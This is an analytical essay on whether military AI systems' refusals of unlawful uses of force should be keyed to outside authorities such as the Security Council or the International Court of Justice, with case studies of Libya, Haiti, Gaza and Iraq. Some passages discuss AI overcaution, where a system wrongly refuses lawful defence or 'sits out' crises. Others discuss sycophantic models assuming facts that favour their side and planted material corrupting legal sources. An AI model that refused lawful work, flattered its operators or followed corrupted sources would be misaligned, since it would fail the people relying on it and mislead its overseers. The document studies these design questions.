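# Tying an AI's Judgments on the Use of Force to Authorities Outside the Government That Deploys It

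## The law on the use of force and who interprets it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan operations. A state that deploys such systems could build in a restraint that disposes them to refuse requests that would further an unlawful use of force, or to pass those requests to human reviewers. The restraint would need an interpretation of the law. The obvious source is the government, whose lawyers already produce a national interpretation. The alternative is an outside authority, meaning a body or text that the deploying government does not control, such as the United Nations Security Council, the International Court of Justice, or a statement of existing law by independent specialists. No working system of this kind is publicly known. Governments wrote the law on force for one another, without machines in mind, so applying it to AI requires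 inference.

The relevant law is *jus ad bellum*, which governs when a state may use force at all. It is separate from the rules on how a state fights once a war has begun, which protect civilians and prisoners. A strike that hits only a barracks and harms no civilians is still unlawful if the attacking state had no right to use force against the country it struck. An AI that only screens targets for civilians has therefore not checked whether the war is lawful.

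### The ban and its two exceptions

The central rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs. Members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the UN. The word "force" covers more than the rules of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which regulated only "resort to war" and so left states free to argue that their fighting fell short of war. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by a committee of lawyers from more than twenty countries, gives this history and takes "force" to mean armed force, which includes arming rebels abroad but not economic pressure.

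Some defenders of humanitarian intervention argue that the words about territorial integrity leave room for force that aims to save lives, because such force is not aimed at anyone's territory. The committee rejects this argument because the drafters added those words to reassure weaker states and wanted no loopholes. An AI that relied on the sentence alone could easily repeat the failed argument, since the answer to it is in the drafting record.

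The Charter contains two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize states to use force under Chapter VII, and a state may defend itself, or help to defend another, under Article 51. That article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. *Article 51*, a commentary on the provision by Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), explains that not every use of force is an armed attack, so a state can suffer illegal force and still have no right to strike back across the border. The defending state must also report its action to the Council immediately. The International Law Association committee takes the view that failing to report does not make lawful defence unlawful, though it may count as evidence that the action was never defensive.

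When a government invites foreign troops onto its territory to help it, the troops use no force against that state, so Article 2(4) does not apply. The committee therefore declines to call consent a true exception. *What Remains of Law Against War* (O'Connell, 2024) instead lists a government's right to invite military assistance as a third limitation on the ban. The disagreement rarely changes the result, but it would affect how a designer orders the checks. A system that checked only for an authorization or an armed attack would wrongly refuse a deployment that the host had requested. Any system that accepts consent would also need some way to tell whether the consent was valid.

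Even after an armed attack, self-defence must satisfy two further conditions. The first, necessity, means that no effective measure short of force would protect the state. Lawyers usually trace this condition to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces pursued Canadian rebels into the United States. In the correspondence that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster limited self-defence to cases where the necessity is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". States do not apply those words literally. A country under missile attack, for example, need not try diplomacy first if that would plainly be futile.

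Proportionality is a separate test. The committee weighs the harm that defensive force does against its legitimate aims, which are to halt the attack and, on the wider of two competing views, to prevent it from continuing. People often misread the test as requiring the response to match the attack in scale. Meeting both conditions does not make force lawful if it was not defensive to begin with, so even a small, careful operation is unlawful if it does not respond to an armed attack.

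### Who speaks on these rules, and who speaks first

Several bodies outside any one government pronounce on this law:

- The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and holding a veto, and its decisions bind every UN member.
- The General Assembly gives each member one vote and can recommend, by a two-thirds majority, what states should do about peace and security.
- Regional organizations can take enforcement action only with the Council's authorization.
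- The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions.
- Expert bodies such as the International Law Association publish restatements of the law, which bind nobody.

A government does not, however, need permission to use force in self-defence. Under Article 51, a state that is attacked can respond first and then report to the Council. It has to decide alone whether there was an armed attack and whether force is necessary, because waiting could be fatal. Its judgment stands unless the Council takes effective measures. The Council often cannot act, since any permanent member can block it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. The Assembly then deplored the invasion as aggression by 141 votes, as O'Connell recounts, but it had no power to order a withdrawal.

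Nolte and Randelzhofer write that states now invoke self-defence for almost every use of force they undertake on their own authority, and that the resulting disputes are more often about facts than about the meaning of the law. This is a problem for any outside authority, because the government claiming self-defence usually holds the facts.

### From the Kellogg-Briand Pact to Nuremberg

The dispute over whether a state may also be the *last* judge of its own defence predates the Charter. It hardly arose before the twentieth century, because states could wage war freely and claimed self-defence mainly for political effect. The Kellogg-Briand Pact, signed in Paris on 27 August 1928, gave the claim legal weight. Its parties condemned recourse to war and renounced it as an instrument of national policy. The text does not mention self-defence.

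Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State, addressed the omission in a speech that his government circulated in a diplomatic note of 23 June 1928, which the Irish parliament printed in its debates (Oireachtas, 1929). Kellogg held that every nation may defend its territory and "alone is competent to decide" when its defence calls for war. The only check he offered was world opinion, since the world would applaud a state that had a good case. He also refused to define self-defence, because unscrupulous governments would find it too easy to shape events to fit an agreed definition. A fixed test for an AI raises the same concern, because a government that knows the test can arrange the facts it supplies.

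The American government reported that none of the governments that had replied, including Germany and Japan, disagreed with this reading. Some went further, such as Britain, which reserved its freedom of action in "certain regions" that it did not name. Sellars, in *The Defence Response to the ‘Crimes Against Peace’ Charge*, found an internal Foreign Office memorandum that listed them, from Egypt to Afghanistan. The jurist Clyde Eagleton complained at the time that such exceptions destroyed the Pact's whole meaning.

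At Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the leaders of Nazi Germany after the Second World War, the defence used Kellogg's words. Hermann Jahrreiss, counsel for General Alfred Jodl, argued that every state is "sole judge" of whether it is fighting in self-defence, and that Germany had made that judgment. Hartley Shawcross, the British chief prosecutor, agreed that a state decides in the first instance whether it must defend itself, but said its decision is not final, just as a person who kills and pleads self-defence does not get to rule on the plea.

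The tribunal took the same line on the invasion of Norway in 1940, which the defence had presented as a preventive measure against an Allied landing. The judges held that whether such action was defensive or aggressive must be "subject to investigation and adjudication if international law is ever to be enforced". According to a United Nations historical review of aggression, which sets out the passage, they applied the *Caroline* formula and found that Germany had wanted bases for attacking Britain and France, and had not acted to forestall an imminent landing. The evidence included an admiral's entry of 26 March 1940 in German naval records, which dismissed the prospect of a British landing as not serious. PHDN reproduces the page of the judgment that cites it.

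Sellars thinks that Shawcross stretched the Pact well beyond what its signatories had meant, and the diplomatic record supports that view. George Blewett, a defence lawyer at the parallel trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo, called the Nuremberg ruling "obviously at variance with the past theory". This criticism of the precedent is hard to answer as history, but it matters less for the law since 1945, because Article 51 expressly leaves the Council's authority intact while a state defends itself. A state that has accepted those terms can no longer claim to be the final judge of its own self-defence.

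The timing of the tribunal's ruling is a more important limit for AI. The tribunal ruled after the war, when it had the defeated side's papers, and like Shawcross it left the first decision on whether to use force to the state. An AI's restraint would have to operate when that first decision is made. Tying it to an outside authority therefore requires something Nuremberg did not provide, an outside judgment made before the force begins and before evidence like the admiral's diary is available.

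### How a government produces its own reading

The United States is a useful example because so much of its procedure is public. *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, a critical commentary on the administration from Executive Functions, estimates that more than 20,000 lawyers work in the executive branch. Courts never review most of what these lawyers approve. The Constitution charges the president with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, which requires deciding what they mean, and the president's interpretation binds the rest of the executive branch. In practice, presidents delegate interpretation to the attorney general, who by custom delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel, a small unit of the Justice Department. Lawyers at the Pentagon and other agencies must follow the Justice Department's answer.

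The Office of Legal Counsel aims to give its "best understanding of what the law requires", but it also counts helping the president to achieve lawful objectives among its responsibilities. These aims have been in tension under successive administrations, whose lawyers have sometimes blocked what a president wanted. But the government's interpretation can change with the president. After the attacks of September 2001, the George W. Bush administration claimed a right to act against threats that were still remote. By 2016, as the International Law Association committee records, the White House was again requiring an imminent attack, although the Charter had not changed. An AI tied to the national interpretation would presumably have accepted some operations in 2002 that it would have refused in 2016.

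Two events in February 2025 tightened presidential control over legal interpretation in the executive branch. An executive order made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties", and barred employees from advancing a contrary view as the position of the United States without permission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also dismissed the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the services' most senior uniformed lawyers. He said the department wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks". Executive Functions presents the dismissals as part of an effort to remove legal obstacles inside the executive branch, but acknowledges that the president's role as chief legal interpreter has a long history.

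The order probably matters more than the dismissals for an AI's restraint, because military lawyers mostly advise on how forces fight, while the decision to use force at all is made higher up. The quoted rule covers employees and does not mention software, but it does govern the officials who write an AI's instructions. If they told a system to refuse "unlawful" uses of force without defining the word, the executive branch would naturally take it to mean unlawful as the president or the attorney general interprets the law.

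Lawyers can favor their government's position even when that government respects the law, but the extreme case of Nazi Germany shows how far this bias can go. Lange's *Claiming Legality* studies the German lawyers who justified the attack on Poland in 1939. One of their arguments was that the Kellogg-Briand Pact had no normative content and so could not bind Germany.

### The argument for an outside authority

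The case for looking beyond the government can be put in three steps:

1. A restraint keyed to the law is only as firm as whoever interprets the law for it.
2. The deploying government is an interested interpreter of the law on force.
3. So the interpretation should come from somewhere else.

The first step seems almost self-evident, and giving the AI the Charter to interpret for itself would not avoid it. The AI would become the interpreter, and its reading would depend on its training, which the government or its contractor controls. The sections on what the AI checks and on keeping its legal reference current examine how far a restraint can work without fresh interpretation.

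The second step is well supported as a claim about incentives. But an interested party is not always wrong, and a government may hold intelligence that no outside body has seen. The step is most open to challenge on these two points, and the sections on new theories of self-defence, human review and constitutional objections discuss them.

The third step follows from the first two only if we also assume that some outside authority is less partial than the government and states its position in time and clearly enough for a machine to apply. Russia's veto in 2022 is reason enough not to take that for granted, since the state using force was a member of the body judging it. The following sections test the assumption for the Council, the Assembly, regional organizations, the Court and expert restatements in turn, and then compare their answers on the same wars.

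## Deciding what the AI checks and what it does with the answer

An outside authority can restrain an AI only if the AI consults it at the right moment and acts on the answer. Designers would decide in peacetime how that works. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law on force neglects this stage. That law covers the start and conduct of war, but engineers write legal interpretations into the software that will shape the fighting before a war begins.

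Two published proposals come close to describing the mechanism. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want governments to use AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They want this refusal built into the agent because punishment works poorly here. Immunity rules shield officials from many lawsuits, and an AI agent does not fear prison. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi adapt the idea to relations between states, with an agent that follows instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

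Applying either proposal to the law on the use of force extends it, because neither is mainly about the decision to go to war. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) concentrate on a government's coercive powers at home, such as surveillance and prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on new treaties that states would write for AI. They leave older obligations like the UN Charter for later work, though they mention pre-emptive force as something a new treaty could restrict.

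### Which requests set off a check

According to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the US military is rolling out an "AI-first" approach to warfare from Iran to Venezuela. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) names intelligence analysis, data fusion (merging reports from many sources) and battle management as tasks for which AI agents attract particular interest. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) examines how existing systems could influence a state's decision on whether and when to fight. Checking the legality of every request in all this work would be slow and mostly pointless, so a designer has to choose which requests the AI checks.

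Planning an attack on another country is the clearest trigger for a check, because it comes before any use of force and the request usually names the country. But general staffs also plan for wars they hope never to fight, and a contingency plan is not a use of force. The AI would therefore have to run the check when a plan becomes an order, or when there are signs that it soon will, such as a start date.

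A single campaign can produce thousands of target-selection requests, and the answer on whether the war itself is lawful is the same for nearly all of them. It makes more sense to check the operation once and apply the result to each request, with a new check if the fighting spreads to another country, a ceasefire begins or the Security Council acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a comparable device, a "legal interlock" that blocks any engagement outside the mission plan, alongside a log of who authorised each engagement and under which instrument. In that design, the commander and the legal officer still judge whether an attack spares civilians as the law requires. To cover the law on the use of force as well, the plan would need to include the legal basis for the operation, and the AI would need some reason to trust it.

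Cyber operations need a trigger based on expected effects, because the same request for access can begin very different operations. Copying files from a foreign ministry involves no armed force, but an intrusion that wrecks a dam's controls may well involve it.

Drafting the legal case for war, including the Article 51 letter, harms nobody directly, but it can remove an obstacle to using force. An AI that refused to discuss the law at all, though, would deprive the government of candid advice. One workable rule would let the AI always give its honest assessment, but treat a request for one-sided advocacy in support of a particular operation as part of that operation.

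Checking whole operations also addresses a problem that *Treaty-Following AI* raises about teams of agents. If one agent calculates fuel, another plots routes and a third ranks targets, each can conclude that its own part is lawful even if it recognises that the likely overall result is not. A government could also send a forbidden step to another department whose agents have no restraint. A shared record of the operation would help when work is divided among agents, but preventing a government from switching departments requires restraining every department's agents.

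### Proceed, refuse or escalate

Maas and Olasunkanmi set out a sequence that an agent could work through in its written reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes a step:

1. It looks for legal problems in the goal or in the planned means.
2. It finds the treaty provision at risk and considers the plausible readings of it.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other international law or the rulings of a designated body, and ranks the readings.
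4. It estimates whether the chance of a breach falls within an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty or that body might define.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise carries on.

Running all of this before every action would use too much computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest reusing stored reasoning from similar cases, having specialist agents answer recurring legal questions, and using quick rules of thumb to spot the cases that need full analysis.

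The sequence has one threshold and two outcomes, so adding escalation requires a second threshold. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the probability that an operation is unlawful. The AI could proceed when *p* is below a low value *a*, refuse when it is above a higher value *b*, and escalate to human reviewers in between. Setting *a* equal to *b* eliminates escalation, while moving *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1 escalates almost every case.

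The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target, endangering the allied troops relying on it. An AI that refuses too rarely may help to start an illegal war. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think an agent should avoid every action that might be unlawful, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the required level of assurance as a separate design decision, with options ranging from probabilistic targets to formal guarantees. A formal guarantee seems unattainable for a question like "was there an armed attack?", because the answer depends on disputed facts.

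Language models can already refuse plainly illegal requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models on prompts that explicitly violated humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which reviews the experiment, reports that most models refused more than 90 percent of the 322 prompts and that the best refused over 98 percent. The review calls this ability encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that it would hold up in long exchanges, deliberate attacks or highly autonomous use.

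The result does not carry over easily to the decision to use force. An AI can tell from the request alone that bombing a hospital is illegal, but to judge a request to bomb an airfield, it has to know about events outside the request, such as whether the state is repelling an invasion or launching one. Human soldiers face a similar difficulty. Lawfare notes that orders unlawful on their face are rare, and that most troubling orders are less clear-cut. An AI that refused only in obvious cases would not block most disputed wars, so escalating requests for review is a more important output than refusing them.

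Governments may resist both outputs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, reports that the US Defense Department asked OpenAI for a system that would refuse fewer requests. But the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US military's National Defense University, argues that legal constraints work better when built into a model's objectives and the command process than when applied through occasional outside review.

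### What happens when the authority is silent

An authority can answer yes, answer no, or give no answer. The Security Council says yes when it authorizes force and no when it demands that a state stop. Before force begins, it has often done neither, because of a veto or because nobody has reported to it yet. A court can't answer until someone brings it a case. When there is no answer, the AI's default rule decides the outcome, so a designer who sets that rule is deciding most of the hard cases, even if they treat it as a technical detail.

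Two invented cases show how much depends on what the AI checks and what it does with the answer. In the first, missiles from a neighbouring state hit a country's airfields at dawn, and the country's commanders ask the AI to plan strikes on the launchers. The strikes are lawful if necessary and proportionate. In the second, a government spends three months preparing to intervene in a foreign civil war to stop atrocities, without the host government's invitation or the Security Council's authorization. The intervention is unlawful on the reading of the Charter that the International Law Association committee defends. The outcomes below are inferences from those rules.

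| Default rule | Missile attack at dawn | Planned intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (proceed) | The AI helps with lawful defence at once | The AI helps to start an unlawful war |
| Prohibitive (refuse) | The AI withholds help from a state under attack | The AI withholds help unless the Council authorizes force |
| Escalate | Lawful defence waits for the reviewers | Reviewers have weeks to consider the case |

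The permissive and prohibitive rules each get one case badly wrong. An obvious fix is to make the default depend on the legal ground that the government claims. If the outside authority is silent, the AI would proceed with defence against an attack that has already happened and refuse anything that needs an authorization. This follows the Charter's distinction between self-defence and authorization.

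The weakness of this repair is that the AI's judgment then depends mostly on the ground the government claims. Self-defence is already the usual claim, and a government that knew the rule would describe its intervention that way. The AI would therefore need evidence of the attack itself, ideally from sources that its operators could not easily alter. A designer could also put a time limit on the permissive default, so that the AI helped during the first days of an emergency and then escalated the matter if no Article 51 letter had gone to the Council. The limit would make it harder to run a long war on a bare assertion, though it would not stop an illegal first strike.

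Escalating every case that the outside authorities don't address is probably a compromise for the planned intervention, but its value depends on who the reviewers are. If they work for the government and must follow its legal opinions, the government's interpretation of the law will still decide these cases.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how much the armed forces rely on AI. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, that military AI systems could respond to truly ambiguous constitutional crises by "sitting them out" and leaving them to human forces. Applied to war, this would be a prohibitive default that binds only the AI. A force that can still plan a campaign by hand would lose only time, but one that has handed its planning to software might be unable to fight. The same rule could start as a mild safeguard and become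 something close to a veto as the armed forces came to depend on AI.

### How the agent works out what the law requires

A designer can reduce the number of silent cases by letting the AI infer an answer. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways to do this. The AI could rely on its own judgment of the law, but it might then reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to an existing human authority. They find prediction more appealing, but note that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. The rules on using force are a good example.

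Prediction also needs limits on what the agent may consider. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar it from counting on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon, since none of these makes the conduct legal. They compare the agent to US federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law and may not base that prediction on a judge's corruption. The same reasoning applies to the veto. In February 2022 an AI could have confidently predicted Russia's veto, but that prediction would have been no better evidence of legality than an expected pardon.

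The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the standard method for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still obscure or the result absurd, the interpreter may turn to the drafting record. The United States never ratified the convention, but its State Department has said it regards the convention as a codification of existing law.

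Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents could apply this method, though they cite reasons for caution. Drafting records are often scattered or closed, so designers would have to supply a checked collection and protect it from planted material. It is also hard to tell whether an agent has used the method. In experiments recounted in *Treaty-Following AI*, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify customary law, the rules that arise from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. But when the researchers pressed the models on how they had reached their answers, they found that the models had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups. Newer models may do better, but an agent's ability to describe the method well is weak evidence that it followed it.

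Treaty parties can also write their own interpretive rules and create a special tribunal whose decisions the agents must follow. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that such a tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases as well as real incidents. This may be the most useful part of their proposal for the law on force, because the tribunal could issue those rulings before any fighting began, whereas the Nuremberg judgment came after the war. The agent would still have to decide whether the facts before it matched a ruling. Such a tribunal would be easier to build into a new treaty than to add to the Charter, since existing interpreters may resist losing power. If the tribunal strayed too far from what the parties intended, they might withdraw.

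Even a sound method can leave several reasonable readings of a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes the "best" reading, which a neutral judge would reach, from a merely "defensible" one, which a state's own lawyers might argue. If every party's agents used the best reading, they would behave alike and the treaty would be more stable. But Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored the states' own interests. They do not insist on the best reading and accept that some differences between agents may be tolerable if the parties can overlook them and every agent still respects the treaty's core rule.

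That answer suits a trade agreement better than the law on force, where the choice between two readings can decide whether a war starts. Lawyers found arguments even for the German attack on Poland in 1939, and an AI that proceeded whenever its government had an arguable case would rarely refuse. Models also tend to agree with their users, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that this could lead an agent to assume unlikely facts that favour its own side. A stricter design would have the AI act on the best reading of the law. If that reading made the operation unlawful but there was a serious argument to the contrary, the AI would escalate the legal question.

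### Five criteria for comparing authorities

The workshop proceedings of O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons for preferring law to ethics as a constraint on AI: it has more legitimacy, its sources are few and recognised, its demands are more precise, and it has procedures for settling disputes. These advantages vary a good deal between the bodies that pronounce on force. Adapted to that choice, and with the problem of timing added, they suggest five criteria:

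- *Independence from the deploying state* depends on whether the government can appoint, dismiss, block or overrule those who interpret the law.
- *Clarity* means that two competent readers with the same facts would draw the same answer from what the authority has said.
- *Availability before the act* requires an answer to exist when the request arrives.
- *Range of cases covered* concerns how many of the usual justifications the authority addresses, including self-defence, invitation by a host government and force against armed groups abroad.
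- *Resistance to manipulation* is the difficulty of changing the answer by staging facts, pressing members for votes or corrupting the texts that the AI reads.

A dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic shows why independence matters. The department wanted to use AI systems for "any lawful use", without limits set by the company. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) objects that this phrase offers little comfort when an administration takes its own approach to its duties under international law. Control over who is appointed as a military lawyer matters too, as well as control over the opinions those lawyers give. Hegseth dismissed senior military lawyers and said he was changing how the department vets their replacements, according to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*.

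The criteria conflict with one another. A written text is available at any hour and can cover every kind of force, but it cannot establish who fired first. A council or court can examine the facts of one case and give a clear answer, but usually after the fighting has started.

Making the authority independent of the deploying state also does not protect it from that state's rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single American judge could change the law for every law-following agent at once, and they suggest using panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. The danger is greater for an army, because a rival that controlled one vote or forged one ruling could halt all of the army's AI systems on the morning of an attack.

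## Using Security Council authorization as the test

The Security Council is the only outside authority that can make lawful a war the Charter would otherwise forbid. This suggests a simple test, in which the AI helps with an operation only if the Council has authorized it. The Council publishes its resolutions, so the AI could check them.

The Charter contains no standard form for a Security Council decision authorizing force. Its drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no standing force was ever created. The Council instead began authorizing willing states to fight with their own armies. The International Law Association committee regards this power as long accepted and connects it to Article 42, which lets the Council act by air, sea or land. An authorization needs nine votes and no veto, and an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto.

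### How to read a resolution

To decide whether a resolution covers an operation, the AI would have to answer six questions:

1. *Finding.* Has the Council found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, as Article 39 requires?
2. *Permission.* Does a numbered paragraph permit force? The Council avoids the words "use of force" and writes "all necessary measures" or "all necessary means" instead.
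3. *Actors.* Which states or organizations may act, and must they do anything first?
4. *Task.* What may they use force to achieve?
5. *Territory.* Where may they use it?
6. *Period.* When does the permission end, and has a later resolution changed the date?

Resolution 1973 on Libya, reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), is a good first case for this test. The Council adopted it as forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi. A more recent case is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793 (2025)* on Haiti. Armed gangs there had grown too strong for a Kenyan-led security mission, so the Council replaced the mission with a larger Gang Suppression Force.

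| Question | Libya, 17 March 2011 | Haiti, 30 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 10 to 0, with 5 abstentions | 12 to 0, with 3 abstentions |
| Finding | Threat to international peace and security | Threat to international peace and security and to regional stability |
| Permission | "All necessary measures" | "All necessary measures" |
| Actors | Member states that have notified the UN Secretary-General | Member states taking part in the force, with at most 5,550 personnel |
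| Task | Protect civilians under threat of attack; enforce a ban on flights | Fight gangs, guard key sites, support the Haitian police and army |
| Territory | Libya, but with no foreign occupation force | Haiti |
| Period | No end date | Twelve months; a later resolution moved the end to 31 March 2027 |

The first two questions are easy to answer here, because both resolutions also contain the words "Acting under Chapter VII". Those words alone prove little, since the Council also uses Chapter VII to impose sanctions and make recommendations.

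The other questions often depend on facts outside the text. A state had to notify the Secretary-General before it used force in Libya, and to enforce the flight ban it also had to notify the head of the Arab League. An AI asked to plan strikes would need information about whether its government had done so. The permission to protect civilians also applied "notwithstanding" an arms embargo in an earlier resolution, so one could argue that states were allowed to arm the rebels. An AI that had only Resolution 1973 would miss this issue. A search for "all necessary measures" would also miss a separate permission to use "all measures commensurate to the specific circumstances" when inspecting ships and aircraft for weapons.

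The original twelve-month mandate for the force in Haiti ended on 30 September 2026, but the Council had voted the day before to extend it, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). An AI that had only the 2025 resolution would have started refusing lawful requests at the beginning of October. The permission also depends on the force's rules of engagement, which are not in the resolution. The force's special representative draws them up in consultation with the force commander and the Haitian government.

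A mandate's territorial limits are simpler to apply. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025), Russia's representative noted that American forces were deployed off Venezuela and suggested that the sponsors of the Haiti resolution might find a "creative way" to link the resolution to action against drug cartels there. An AI could reject that argument from the text alone, because the mandate covers Haiti.

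### When the wording is ambiguous

Searching for a few fixed phrases would not reliably identify authorizations, because the Council does not use them consistently. In 1992 it acted under Chapter VII and called upon states to take "all measures necessary" to get aid into Bosnia. Lawyers usually count that as permission to use force, although the Council did not write "authorizes". In 2015, in Resolution 2249, it called upon states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, but did not mention Chapter VII. The International Law Association committee lists that resolution, which it calls controversial, among those that acknowledged self-defence without authorizing force.

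In *Resolution 2803 (2025)* on Gaza, adopted on 17 November 2025, the UN Security Council authorized an International Stabilization Force to use "all necessary measures". But it did not cite Chapter VII, and it found a threat to "regional" peace instead of the usual "international" peace.

These choices were deliberate, according to Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803, and what does it mean* (2025). Since 1991, diplomats have taken the absence of the words "acting under Chapter VII" as a sign that the Council is not using its Chapter VII powers. The custom began when drafters removed the phrase from a resolution on aid to northern Iraq to avoid a Chinese veto. In 2025 a country in the region apparently did not want a clear Chapter VII precedent on Palestine. Chatham House still concludes that the Council granted a Chapter VII mandate, because the Charter does not require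 the phrase and the Council can permit "all necessary measures" only under that chapter.

The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan* draws the opposite conclusion from the omission. It argues that the Council avoided binding enforcement measures and that verbs like "endorses" and "calls on" make the obligations largely recommendations. But those verbs are in other paragraphs, and the paragraph on the force begins with "Authorizes". The International Law Association committee also considers a reference to Chapter VII desirable but not essential. Chatham House has the better argument, though an AI that followed the diplomats' custom would get the answer wrong.

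The limits of the Gaza mandate are harder to establish. The force may demilitarize the territory, protect civilians, help secure aid corridors and take on "additional tasks as may be necessary" to support President Trump's peace plan. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025), China's representative called the text "vague and unclear" on the force's terms of reference. A sensible rule would let the AI help with the listed tasks and escalate any request that depends on the "additional tasks" clause.

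Using force in Gaza requires either consent or a Chapter VII authorization, and Just Security argues that neither is clearly established for Israel's own interventions. The Council authorized the stabilization force to act, so an Israeli AI could not treat the resolution as permission for Israeli strikes.

On 29 November 2026, Israel's caretaker government approved a pilot deployment of the force, but only to disarm Hamas, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026). This restriction does not narrow the Council's mandate, though contributing states may have to accept it for their troops to enter Gaza. An AI that mistook the restriction for the mandate would wrongly treat guarding an aid convoy as unlawful.

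### Libya and the limits of a mandate

Even when the Council has clearly authorized force, a state can exceed that authorization. The 2011 air campaign in Libya began by stopping Gaddafi's forces from advancing on Benghazi. It continued under NATO command until the end of October, by which time the rebels had overthrown and killed him. Russia and other critics said that states with permission to protect civilians had used it to change the government.

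The intervening states could reasonably reply that civilians would remain in danger as long as Gaddafi held power, so helping the rebels win was a way of protecting them. Britain's representative had said at the time of the vote that the regime had lost its legitimacy. But according to the United Nations record, supporters of the resolution also stressed that its objective was solely to protect civilians. The International Law Association committee allows interpreters to rely on statements made when the Council adopts a text. It also requires any force to be necessary for and proportional to the task the Council set.

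By that standard, a strike on tanks approaching Benghazi is easy to justify, but air support for rebels attacking a town that still backed Gaddafi is much harder, because those rebels were endangering the town's civilians.

An AI that had checked the campaign only once, in March, would probably have missed the change. The fighting had not spread to another country, and there had been no ceasefire or new mandate to trigger a second check. The AI would also need to check again whenever the objective changes. This would not settle the argument, since a planner can describe almost any strike on a hostile government's army as protecting civilians, but it would at least bring the new aim to human reviewers during the campaign.

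The missing end date gave the intervening states more freedom, because an authorization without one lasts until the Council ends it. The Council ended the Libya authorization in October 2011, but a permanent member that wanted to keep fighting could have vetoed that decision. A designer could guard against this by having the AI escalate requests made under an open-ended mandate after a set number of months.

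Broad readings also make later mandates harder to get. The International Law Association committee suggests that this partly explains why some members were reluctant to authorize force in Syria in 2013. The Council might be more willing to authorize force by states whose AI systems verifiably kept to the text of their mandates, although nobody has tested this.

### Iraq and the revival of an old authorization

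In Iraq in 2003, the dispute was over whether any authorization existed. The United States and Britain based their case on three resolutions:

- In Resolution 678 (1990), the Council authorized force to get Iraq out of Kuwait, to uphold later resolutions and to restore peace in the area.
- In Resolution 687 (1991), it set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction.
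- In Resolution 1441 (2002), it found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply.

According to the "revival" argument, the ceasefire only suspended the Council's 1990 authorization of force, Resolution 678, so Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms brought it back. The Justice Department's *Effect of UNSCR on President's Authority to Use Military Force Against Iraq* points out that the Council twice recalled Resolution 678 in its 2002 resolution and reminded Iraq of its warnings of "serious consequences". *International Law and the 2003 Campaign against Iraq* similarly argues that Iraq's repeated breaches kept the original authorization in force. Britain also relied on the revival argument but thought the Council itself had to find the breach, while the United States did not think a new finding was needed.

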